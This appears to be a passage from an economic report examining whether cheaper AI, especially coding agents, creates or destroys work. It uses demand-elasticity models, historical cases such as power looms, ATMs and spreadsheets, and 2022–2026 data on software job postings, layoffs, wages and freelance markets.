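### What recent models add

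The calculation so far counts only hours of work, but people who lose a job have to find another. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates this process with 300 people and 25 firms. AI systems also apply for jobs, and in the main version they cost 70 per cent of the human wage. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough, add positions when they expect the extra sales to justify the cost, and dismiss a person if replacing them with AI saves more than the dismissal costs.

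| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment | Fall in number of people employed | Positions without AI | Positions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 points | 21.6 | 245 | 291 |
| 2 | 4.1 points | 12.2 | 250 | 312 |
| 4 | 0.7 points | 2.2 | 263 | 349 |
| 8 | 0.3 points | 0.8 | 277 | 367 |

AI ends up with about a third of the jobs at every elasticity. At an elasticity of 4 or 8, firms create enough new positions to absorb the AI workers, and unemployment hardly rises (at 8, the increase is too small to distinguish from zero). When Fofanah stops firms from adding positions, unemployment rises by 23.7 points.

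More surprisingly, unemployment rises less when AI is cheaper, by 4.1 points compared with 9.2 when AI costs as much as a person. At the higher price, firms have less reason to expand, but AI applicants still win many of the openings because they apply for more jobs and never stop applying. The direction of the effect agrees with the project example, where free computing lowered the threshold to one. Its size depends on treating AI as a rival applicant, an assumption that poorly fits a firm that simply buys a subscription.

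Fofanah calls the parameters stylised and doesn't offer the results as forecasts. The simulation keeps wages fixed and has an AI system take over a whole position, so it doesn't cover cases like the project that needs 40 hours of human work alongside AI. It also excludes elasticities of one or below, the cases that should worry workers most.

The elasticities in the table describe the demand facing one firm, and each firm's price depends only on its own output. As with sellers of the same AI model, one firm could face an elasticity of 4 while the elasticity for the whole market is below one. The reassuring rows apply only if nearly all of each firm's growth comes from new demand rather than from customers who leave other firms.

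*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models a whole economy instead of one market. Automation takes tasks from workers (the displacement effect), but it also lowers costs, which raises output and the demand for labour (the productivity effect). In the model, better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is well above standard estimates. However, much of the evidence for those estimates comes from robots and earlier kinds of automation, and an agent that can write, test and repair a program may replace a programmer much more easily than a robot replaces a factory worker.

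In this model, the same technology can also raise wages while slightly reducing hours worked. Higher wages lead people to have slightly more children, and looking after them takes time away from work.

A version of Jevons's paradox can occur within one person's job. In the model in *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026), someone who gets better at a task spends more time on it only if the tasks in the job can substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution above one. If the job needs a fixed amount of each task, the worker finishes the easier one sooner and spends the time saved on other tasks.

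For example, suppose an analyst divides her time equally between querying data and interviewing customers, and can shift effort between the two fairly easily (the model's parameter for this is 2). She then becomes able to query twice as fast. If more data can largely make up for fewer interviews (an elasticity of 2), the share of her time spent on queries rises from 50 to about 63 per cent. If she needs both (an elasticity of 0.5), it falls to about 40 per cent. Because her total hours are fixed, we can't use this example to predict how many analysts the firm will employ.

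Substitution hurt the analysts in Steele and Cruz's example, where AI could replace people. It helps the data work in Koren and colleagues' result, where one kind of task replaces another and the same person does both. Their model also covers AI that a worker has to supervise. If the job includes an essential task that the AI can't do, the worker never spends all her time supervising, however capable the AI becomes at everything else.

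### Cloth, steel and cars

Textile manufacturing is one long historical test of these conditions. According to *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), power looms eventually removed 98 per cent of the labour in a yard of cloth, but the number of factory weaving jobs grew during the nineteenth century. When a yard takes 2 per cent of the old labour, output has to grow 50-fold to keep the same number of weavers at work. In American cotton textiles as a whole, output per worker-hour rose nearly 30-fold over the century and consumption rose 100-fold, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019). If imports and exports made little difference, total hours worked more than tripled.

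Fast productivity growth doesn't by itself determine what happens to employment in an industry. In the same period, output per hour grew by about 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year in American corn, oats and wheat, not much slower than the 3 per cent in cotton textiles and steel. Yet farming's share of employment shrank while jobs in textiles and steel multiplied. The difference lay in demand, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of farming with software.

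The growth in manufacturing jobs later reversed. Broadwoven textile mills employed more than 300,000 production workers in the United States in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign competition explains some of the losses, especially in textiles after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. His estimates of the elasticity of demand fall sharply in all three industries he studied.

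| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen explains the fall with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people put the same material to uses of very different value. As with the insurer's projects, buyers take up the most valuable uses first, such as a first set of clothes. Once they have also bought cloth for less valuable uses, such as curtains, a lower price increases sales only a little.

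Suppose a market contains 1,000 possible software projects, with values spread evenly between $0 and $20,000. Labour at $100 an hour is the only cost, and buyers commission every project worth more than its price.

| Price | Hours per project | Projects bought | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | 180 | 100 | 18,000 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |
| $4,000 | 40 | 800 | 32,000 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 950 | 9,500 |

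Total hours rise until buyers have commissioned half the possible projects, then fall. Bessen proves that elasticity drops from above one to below one in this way for several common patterns of value, including the bell curve. His estimates for cloth, steel and cars assume one of those patterns, so a decline was bound to appear, and the data determined when. Still, the fitted curves quite closely track employment in each industry over about a century or more, which they would not do if the idea were badly wrong.

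For software, the effect depends on how many of the possible projects people have already bought. If Levie is right that most have never started, the market is still near the top of the table, and lower prices should create work. But if the price falls quickly, the market could pass the peak in total hours before many people have been hired. A drop straight from $18,000 to $1,000 would cut total hours almost by half, whereas a gradual fall would raise them at first. New uses for software would add to the possible projects and postpone the decline, and Bessen notes that past forecasts of technological unemployment consistently failed to foresee new uses.

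The comparison with cloth has other limits. A loom that did 98 per cent of the weaving still needed a weaver for the rest, and the weaver's skill at running several looms became more valuable. An engineer who supervises several agents is in a similar position, but agents are already starting to supervise one another. Bessen's model excludes machines that replace people completely. In 2018 he expected AI to leave most jobs only partly automated for the next 10 or 20 years, partly because it still failed "miserably" at many tasks people do, which is much less true now. He had also found that automation had largely eliminated only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, the elevator operator, but an occupation can lose most of its workers and still appear in the census.

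The growth in weaving jobs also did not protect the people who used to weave by hand. Steele and Cruz describe how less-skilled power-loom workers replaced artisan weavers, in harsh conditions and at half the pay. Factory wages stagnated for decades before rising sharply in the late nineteenth century. Bessen attributes the delay to the time it took to standardise skills and training. If demand for software expands in a similar way, programmers could also wait decades for higher pay.

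### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are probably the best-known example of jobs surviving automation. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, which took over some of the tellers' most common tasks. Bessen reports that the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent more of their time selling financial products and dealing with customers whose needs a machine couldn't meet.

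These figures fall slightly short of the condition. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, the number of branches would have had to rise by 54 per cent to keep the same number of tellers. A rise of 43 per cent implies about 7 per cent fewer tellers in urban branches. But total teller employment did not fall, so teller numbers must have risen in other places or kinds of branch, unless the averages are misleading.

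Cash machines were only one reason banks opened new branches. Many states also relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a rising number of bank tellers* (2015). Some banks would have expanded without cash machines. Banks also added branches partly to compete for market share, so the extra branches are weak evidence that customers wanted much more banking because it had become cheaper.

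Teller jobs roughly doubled from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School. But only 339,200 remained by 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects a further 13 per cent fall by 2035. Customers now deposit cheques with their phones and visit branches less, and newer machines can issue cards or connect customers to a teller by video.

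Cash machines did part of the work in a bank branch, while banking apps can make going to the branch unnecessary. AI could have both effects on software teams. Coding agents make an engineering team cheaper to run, which may lead companies to start more teams, but companies may have no reason to keep a team if an agent produces a working tool whenever an office worker asks for one.

Tellers have also found it hard to move into better work. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that only 4 per cent go on to higher-paying roles such as loan officer. In Fofanah's simulation, 94 per cent of dismissed workers eventually found another job, but none of them needed new qualifications or had to learn a different occupation.

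### Bookkeepers and accountants

The spreadsheet is a closer comparison because it made analysis itself cheaper. In 1979 an accountant named Sneider became the first registered owner of VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program that could do in seconds the sums that used to take a person a day. According to a transcript of the radio programme *Planet Money* (WFAE, 2015), spreadsheets replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks, but clients began to ask accountants what would happen if they hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed more. Working out each new answer by hand had been too expensive.

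The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* cites *Planet Money*, which counted 400,000 fewer accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants, a net gain of 200,000 jobs. This supports the idea that spreadsheets increased demand for accounting enough to make up for the work they saved, but the economy also grew a great deal over those decades and would have needed more accountants anyway. The figures also don't show how many of the clerks became accountants.

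In *Predicting AI job exposure*, Evans attributes one surge in the hiring of certified accountants to new reporting rules, which created work unrelated to cheaper spreadsheets. He also warns that job titles are a poor guide to what people do. Accountants kept their title while their work changed, whereas a stock clerk might have become a "posting machine operator" for a few years and then a stock clerk again without changing employer. Some of the apparent shift from clerks to accountants may therefore be a change in job titles.

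The spreadsheet met the condition about irreplaceable human work particularly well. It could recalculate a forecast in seconds, but somebody still had to decide which forecast to make, enter the formulas and explain the result to a client. An AI agent can attempt all three. A manager with a "what if" question can ask the agent directly, as Ramp's employees do, instead of calling an accountant. If the answers are reliable enough to act on, the spreadsheet's history may be more useful for predicting how many questions people will ask than for predicting who will answer them.

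### Pay can move the other way

Hours worked and pay don't necessarily rise or fall together. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two office jobs that computers transformed in the same decades. According to MIT Sloan, pay is measured in real hourly wages, and the period for accounting clerks is 1980 to 2018.

| Occupation | Employment | Wages |
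|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | −32% | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were computerized. Accounting clerks lost simpler tasks, such as routine sums. The remaining work required more expertise, so fewer people could do it and employers had to pay them more. Inventory clerks lost tasks that had required expertise, so more people could do the job and competition among them held wages down.

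If hours per worker stayed the same, the total pay of accounting clerks fell by about 5 per cent, while that of inventory clerks more than doubled. A rise in average pay can hide hardship, because clerks who lost their jobs no longer count in the average. Bessen also describes a pay gap within a single occupation, graphic design, where the top tenth learned to design for the web and phones and earned high salaries, while the median designer's pay barely moved for 30 years.

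Early evidence on AI is consistent with this. Klein Teeselink and Carey, cited by Steele and Cruz, studied job postings in 39 countries and found that after ChatGPT's launch, advertised wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks.

The effect on programmers' pay depends on whether writing code was the expert part of their job. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it wasn't. If they are right, AI removes the easier work, and engineers could be paid more even if each project needs fewer of them. But if ordinary office workers can now make software, as Jayatillake argues, programming could become more like inventory work, with many more people doing it and less reason to pay them as specialists.

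## What has happened to jobs so far

In October 2026, American employers advertised about 21% fewer software development jobs on Indeed than just before the pandemic, but about 4% more jobs overall, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. Software postings had risen by more than a quarter since the spring of 2025, when coding agents were starting to spread, so the data can support either optimism or pessimism depending on the starting date.

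### Software postings since the pandemic

Indeed publishes a daily index of job postings, set to 100 on 1 February 2020. Some figures below are rough because they come from percentage changes reported by Indeed and others.

| Date | Software postings |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 (peak) | about 230 |
| 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | about 140 |
| 23 January 2025 | about 68 |
| 24 February 2025 (Claude Code's launch) | about 63 |
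| May 2025 | about 62 |
| 23 January 2026 | about 68 |
| 24 February 2026 | about 71 |
| October 2026 | about 79 |

Pallás (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that more than half of the fall came before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't have caused that part. Two weeks after the peak, the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, which went from 0.08 to 5.33 per cent in about a year and a half. A software project costs money now and earns it back years later, so higher rates make fewer projects worthwhile. From 2022, US companies also had to spread the tax deduction for developers' salaries over five years.

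Many companies hired too many engineers during the pandemic, but that doesn't fully explain how far software job postings fell. Banking postings nearly doubled in 2022, yet by February 2025 they were only 7 per cent below their 2020 level, compared with 34 per cent for software postings, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025).

In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the trading firm Citadel Securities published on 24 February, Flight (2026) claimed that software job postings had risen 11 per cent in a year. He was responding to a fictional scenario, popular at the time, in which AI destroys jobs on a large scale. His chart used Indeed's data, but a month earlier Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) had put annual growth at 0.8 per cent.

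Both figures are consistent with the index. It rose from about 68 to 71, or 4 per cent, between the two dates. Over the same weeks of 2025 it had fallen from about 68 to 63, so Flight was comparing with a much lower starting point. Most of the jump from 0.8 to 11 per cent came from the 2025 drop rather than from new advertisements.

Software job postings have kept rising since Flight wrote. Indeed Hiring Lab found in July 2026 that they had grown almost 15 per cent since Claude Code's launch, while postings overall had fallen 7 per cent. The pattern was similar in other occupations that AI could change a lot, which generally lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026 but rebounded the most in the final year.

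Coding agents are only one possible reason for the rebound. Congress restored the immediate tax deduction in July 2025, and occupations that have lost the most postings have the most room to recover. But an American tax change can't explain why software's share of postings also rose in every other large economy Indeed examined except Germany and France.

Some of the new demand is also for people to build AI. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent of the growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47 per cent of software postings on Indeed mention AI. Many of these employers may just want an engineer who can direct a coding agent, which is the kind of demand Levie predicts. The postings therefore don't show how much of the growth comes from cheaper software and how much from the AI investment boom.

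*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled, based partly on openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide. If tech companies have stopped adding openings while American employers in general are adding them, engineers may be starting to spread into other industries, as Levie expects. However, the two datasets cover different countries as well as different employers.

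### Employment and pay

Employers don't fill every job they advertise. Pallás cites an estimate by Greenhouse, a recruiting software company, that 18 to 22 per cent of the postings on its platform were "ghost jobs", which the employer never filled.

Employment has fallen much less than job postings, because a firm that stops hiring takes down its advertisements but keeps most of its staff. Postings fell by about 70 per cent from their peak. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that Pallás gives, the number of people working in computer systems design and related services fell by 5 per cent, from 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million in September 2026. This figure covers everyone employed in the industry, not just programmers, so it includes receptionists at software consultancies and leaves out engineers at banks and hospitals.

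Postings for analysts have done worse than those for developers. By January 2026 software postings had levelled off, but postings in Indeed's data and analytics category were still 10.1 per cent lower than a year earlier and 40.1 per cent below their February 2020 level. Accounting postings had fallen by 9.9 per cent in a year but were still 12.7 per cent above their February 2020 level, according to separate figures from Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). If cheaper analysis were creating a lot of work for analysts, data and analytics postings would probably be growing. Their decline fits what happened at Ramp, where an AI analyst took nearly all the new questions. However, postings for business analysts were already falling steeply between 2023 and 2025, before agents like Ramp's were common.

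Some related occupations have grown. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, from September 2026, reports that between 2023 and 2025 employment rose by about 11 per cent among paralegals and 6 per cent among market-research analysts, compared with about 2.5 per cent nationally. The same article reports losses in other office jobs since the start of 2023, of roughly a tenth in customer service and 15 per cent among secretaries and administrative assistants.

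Advertised pay for software developers rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to December 2025, the same as in the overall labour market. Employers were therefore not raising their pay offers to developers unusually fast, but they weren't cutting them either.

### Why layoff announcements mislead

In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In April, Snap's chief executive mainly blamed AI for about 1,000 job cuts, but an activist investor had just demanded savings. The cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in the augmented reality division, whereas cuts caused by AI would be expected to affect programmers throughout the company. Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May. Press reports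 linked those cuts to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI".

The Economist still lists Block and Intuit among companies replacing people with bots. This contradicts at least Intuit's own account.

Companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 per cent of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because stakeholders prefer that explanation to money problems. In another survey, which *Harvard Business Review* published in January 2026, 21 per cent of more than 1,000 executives had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 per cent had made them because of AI they had put to use.

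Narayanan and Kapoor take this ten-fold gap as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. Dismissals made in anticipation of AI are still partly caused by it, but they don't show that AI could do the work, and some of the employers may have to hire again. The survey predates most of 2026's improvements in agents, so the 2 per cent figure may well be out of date.

Companies rarely attribute layoffs to AI in regulatory filings, though some do in press releases. Since March 2025, New York State has asked firms filing mass layoff notices to tick a box if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had, for cuts affecting 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off. Firms gain nothing by ticking the box, so these filings probably understate AI's role about as much as some press releases overstate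 it.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million workers that employers shed in a typical month, according to The Economist. The pace has picked up. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted an average of about 16,000 announced cuts related to AI a month in 2026, which is still only about 1 per cent of the monthly total.

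Workers report far more job losses than employers do. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey from the summer of 2026 in which about 3 per cent of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. In a workforce of roughly 160 million, that would be almost five million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. About 6 per cent of respondents said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. Goldman's count relies on what employers say and the survey on what workers believe, and neither group necessarily knows what would have happened without AI. Both also leave out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

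### A million new jobs or 1.5 million missing ones

The Economist estimates that AI has created about a million American jobs, far more than the layoffs attributed to it. It found about 320,000 more jobs than would be expected from trends in five industries that build and equip data centres, and about 730,000 more than expected among engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, reached a similar total by searching career histories, mostly from LinkedIn, for jobs that would not exist without AI. He found that they make up about 1 per cent of professional jobs, or around a million.

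Many of these people build AI, adapt it for customers or construct the buildings that house it. An electrician's job wiring a data centre doesn't show that cheaper software creates work for programmers. Many of these jobs could disappear if investment in AI slowed, even if AI kept getting cheaper. The Economist treats demand for cheaper professional services as a separate source of jobs, and suggests that paralegals and market-research analysts have benefited from it. But it gives no evidence on what clients pay for their work, so the two occupations could have grown for other reasons.

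The Burning Glass Institute itself is more pessimistic. In November 2026, it and a group called RAISE US estimated that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its path from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". They say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

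Levanon argues that a low number of layoffs doesn't mean few jobs have disappeared, because a manager can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. The 1.5 million missing jobs are the difference between expected and actual employment. Actual employment already includes any new AI jobs in white-collar work, so the million new AI jobs don't cancel out the missing ones.

The best objection is that the result depends on the choice of trend line. Earlier in 2026, Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, put the shortfall at 3 million, using the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and what seems to be a somewhat larger group of jobs. Changing the years and the definition can therefore double the newer estimate of 1.5 million. *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic*, an economics paper from before the debate about AI, criticises estimates of this kind because falling unemployment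 had boosted job growth before the pandemic. Employers can't keep hiring from the unemployed at the same rate once few people are out of work. The Economist's estimate has a similar weakness, since it also counts jobs above a trend.

The two sides also define white-collar work differently. Levanon's earlier estimate counts everyone who works in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, whatever their job. The Economist counts by occupation. According to AEI, it finds that the country has added roughly 3 million white-collar jobs since late 2022. An accountant who leaves a consultancy for a hospital drops out of Levanon's count but stays in The Economist's. Some of the missing jobs may therefore have moved to other industries.

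Levanon gives good reasons to doubt that over-hiring by tech companies explains his 3 million missing jobs. The information sector, the closest to tech, accounts for only 246,000 of them. Banks, insurers, consultancies and law firms account for most of the rest, and he says they didn't over-hire. He also argues that the effect of a temporary shock should fade, but the gap was still widening in early 2026.

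Interest rates are harder to rule out, because they affect banks and consultancies too. The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on AI, because these sectors started to lose jobs around early 2023, when few firms used AI for much (Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy*, February 2026). Finance and insurance companies were among those advertising more jobs in October 2026, when total US openings reached 7.7 million, the most in over two years (official figures in Indianapolis Business Journal's *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years*, 2026). If that continues, part of the gap may close.

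Both estimates measure the net effect of everything that has affected employment. A shortfall of 1.5 million could mean that cheaper office work has created no extra demand, or that it has created a lot of extra demand and AI has done the additional work.

### Young developers

Employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown, according to the Stanford AI Index figures that Pallás cites. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) compares this fall with the 15 per cent rise in software listings. Both can be true because few of the listings are for beginners. In the first quarter of 2026, 69.3 per cent of software postings on Indeed were for senior roles and only 4.5 per cent were entry-level, as classified by the tasks involved (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026).

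Beginners had few openings even before AI. Between 2019 and 2025 the entry-level share of tech postings fell by just over one percentage point, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points. Engineers with a few years' experience may therefore have lost more openings than new graduates.

ABC17 News reports an even steeper decline at large public technology companies, where workers aged 21 to 25 fell from 15.0 per cent of staff in January 2023 to 6.8 per cent in July 2025. A hiring freeze alone would produce much of this fall, because a 24-year-old hired in 2022 had left the age group by 2025.

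For the same reason, comparing younger with older developers doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Higher interest rates affect a whole company, but if it stops hiring, young people suffer most because most of them don't work there yet. The comparison is better at ruling out a collapse in demand for software, which should have reduced the number of older developers too.

The Burning Glass researchers compared industries. In those where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. This makes a general slowdown a less likely explanation for the drop. However, Indeed points out that the industries most exposed to AI also tend to have more remote work, and researchers at the New York Fed have linked recent graduates' difficulties more closely to remote work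 than to AI.

Young people in general are doing better than young developers. The Economist notes that unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 is above the national rate, but by almost the smallest margin in decades. According to a report covered in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026), AI is not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. But a large fall in employment among young programmers would barely change the figures for everyone in their early twenties, because most of them work in other fields.

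Even if AI caused these losses, companies could still be buying more software and employing more people to make it, while choosing experienced engineers over beginners. Indeed's figures are consistent with this, since senior roles made up 71 per cent of the growth in software postings in the year to May 2026.

### Firms and occupations that use more AI

Interest rates rose for every American firm, so comparing firms that use a lot of AI with firms that use little can remove some of the effect of higher rates. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve study, finds no sign that firms or industries with higher adoption advertise fewer jobs. Chen and Stratton's study of software firms also found no significant change in employment after firms adopted coding agents, though it could have missed a fairly large fall in the number of engineers.

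The Federal Reserve study counts all of a firm's postings together, so a bank that replaced its analyst postings with the same number of sales postings would show no change. The study acknowledges that AI may be hurting particular groups in this way. Firms that adopt AI early may also have been growing faster already, which would hide a negative effect. Even without these problems, the comparison would show only whether a firm's hiring rose or fell, not whether its customers bought more because its prices were lower.

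Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used records of how people use Claude to sort 321 occupations by exposure to AI, then followed them from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. Slok has predicted more work for lawyers and accountants, but the study doesn't yet show such a gain.

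Vanguard, an investment company, found almost the opposite for pay. After the second quarter of 2023, real wages rose by 3.8 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.7 per cent elsewhere, according to Axios' *AI is creating more work, countering the doomers for now* (2025). Vanguard judged exposure from official descriptions of each job's tasks rather than records of AI use, so the two studies put different occupations in the exposed group.

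Edlich and Slok's method removes lasting differences between occupations and anything that affected all of them equally in a given year, but not shocks that hit exposed occupations harder, such as the end of the tech hiring boom. The wage effect they find is also largest among low earners, at 24.3 per cent for service workers, and insignificant among top earners, so it is a poor guide to what is happening to software engineers, most of whom are well paid.

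### Freelancers

A client can stop hiring freelancers immediately, while a company may take years to reorganise a department. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that freelancers in the fields most exposed to generative AI had lost both work and earnings. The 2026 report itself compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Chin, Kala and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI and freelancers complement each other.

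Of 63 categories of work, 43 either were common in ChatGPT use and lost share on Upwork between 2023 and 2025, or were less common in ChatGPT use and gained share. Content writing is the clearest case of substitution. Its postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, probably because many clients now draft their own blog posts and product descriptions with ChatGPT.

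Clients still pay people for larger projects that involve AI. Fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher for postings related to AI than for others in the same category and month. Some of these clients want a freelancer to connect an AI model to an app or correct its output. This fits the idea that cheaper AI creates related work for people. But the projects also combine slightly more tasks, and a higher budget per project doesn't mean that clients are spending more in total.

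All the categories are on one platform, so general economic conditions are unlikely to explain why writing fell so much faster than the rest. Changes in fashion or in other software could explain it, and Chin and colleagues don't claim to have isolated AI's effect. They report shares of postings, and a category's share can rise while its number of jobs falls. The report is therefore an incomplete test of the demand mechanism, but it comes closer than employment figures do because it records what buyers choose to pay people for.

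Some software categories gained share of Upwork's postings between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while others lost it. Web development fell 1.98 percentage points and mobile development rose 2.27, so their combined share stayed about the same. Quality-assurance testing rose 0.58 points, as one would expect if clients had more code to check. Data analysis and testing lost about a quarter of its share, as did scripts and utilities, the small programs that Jayatillake expects office workers to make for themselves.
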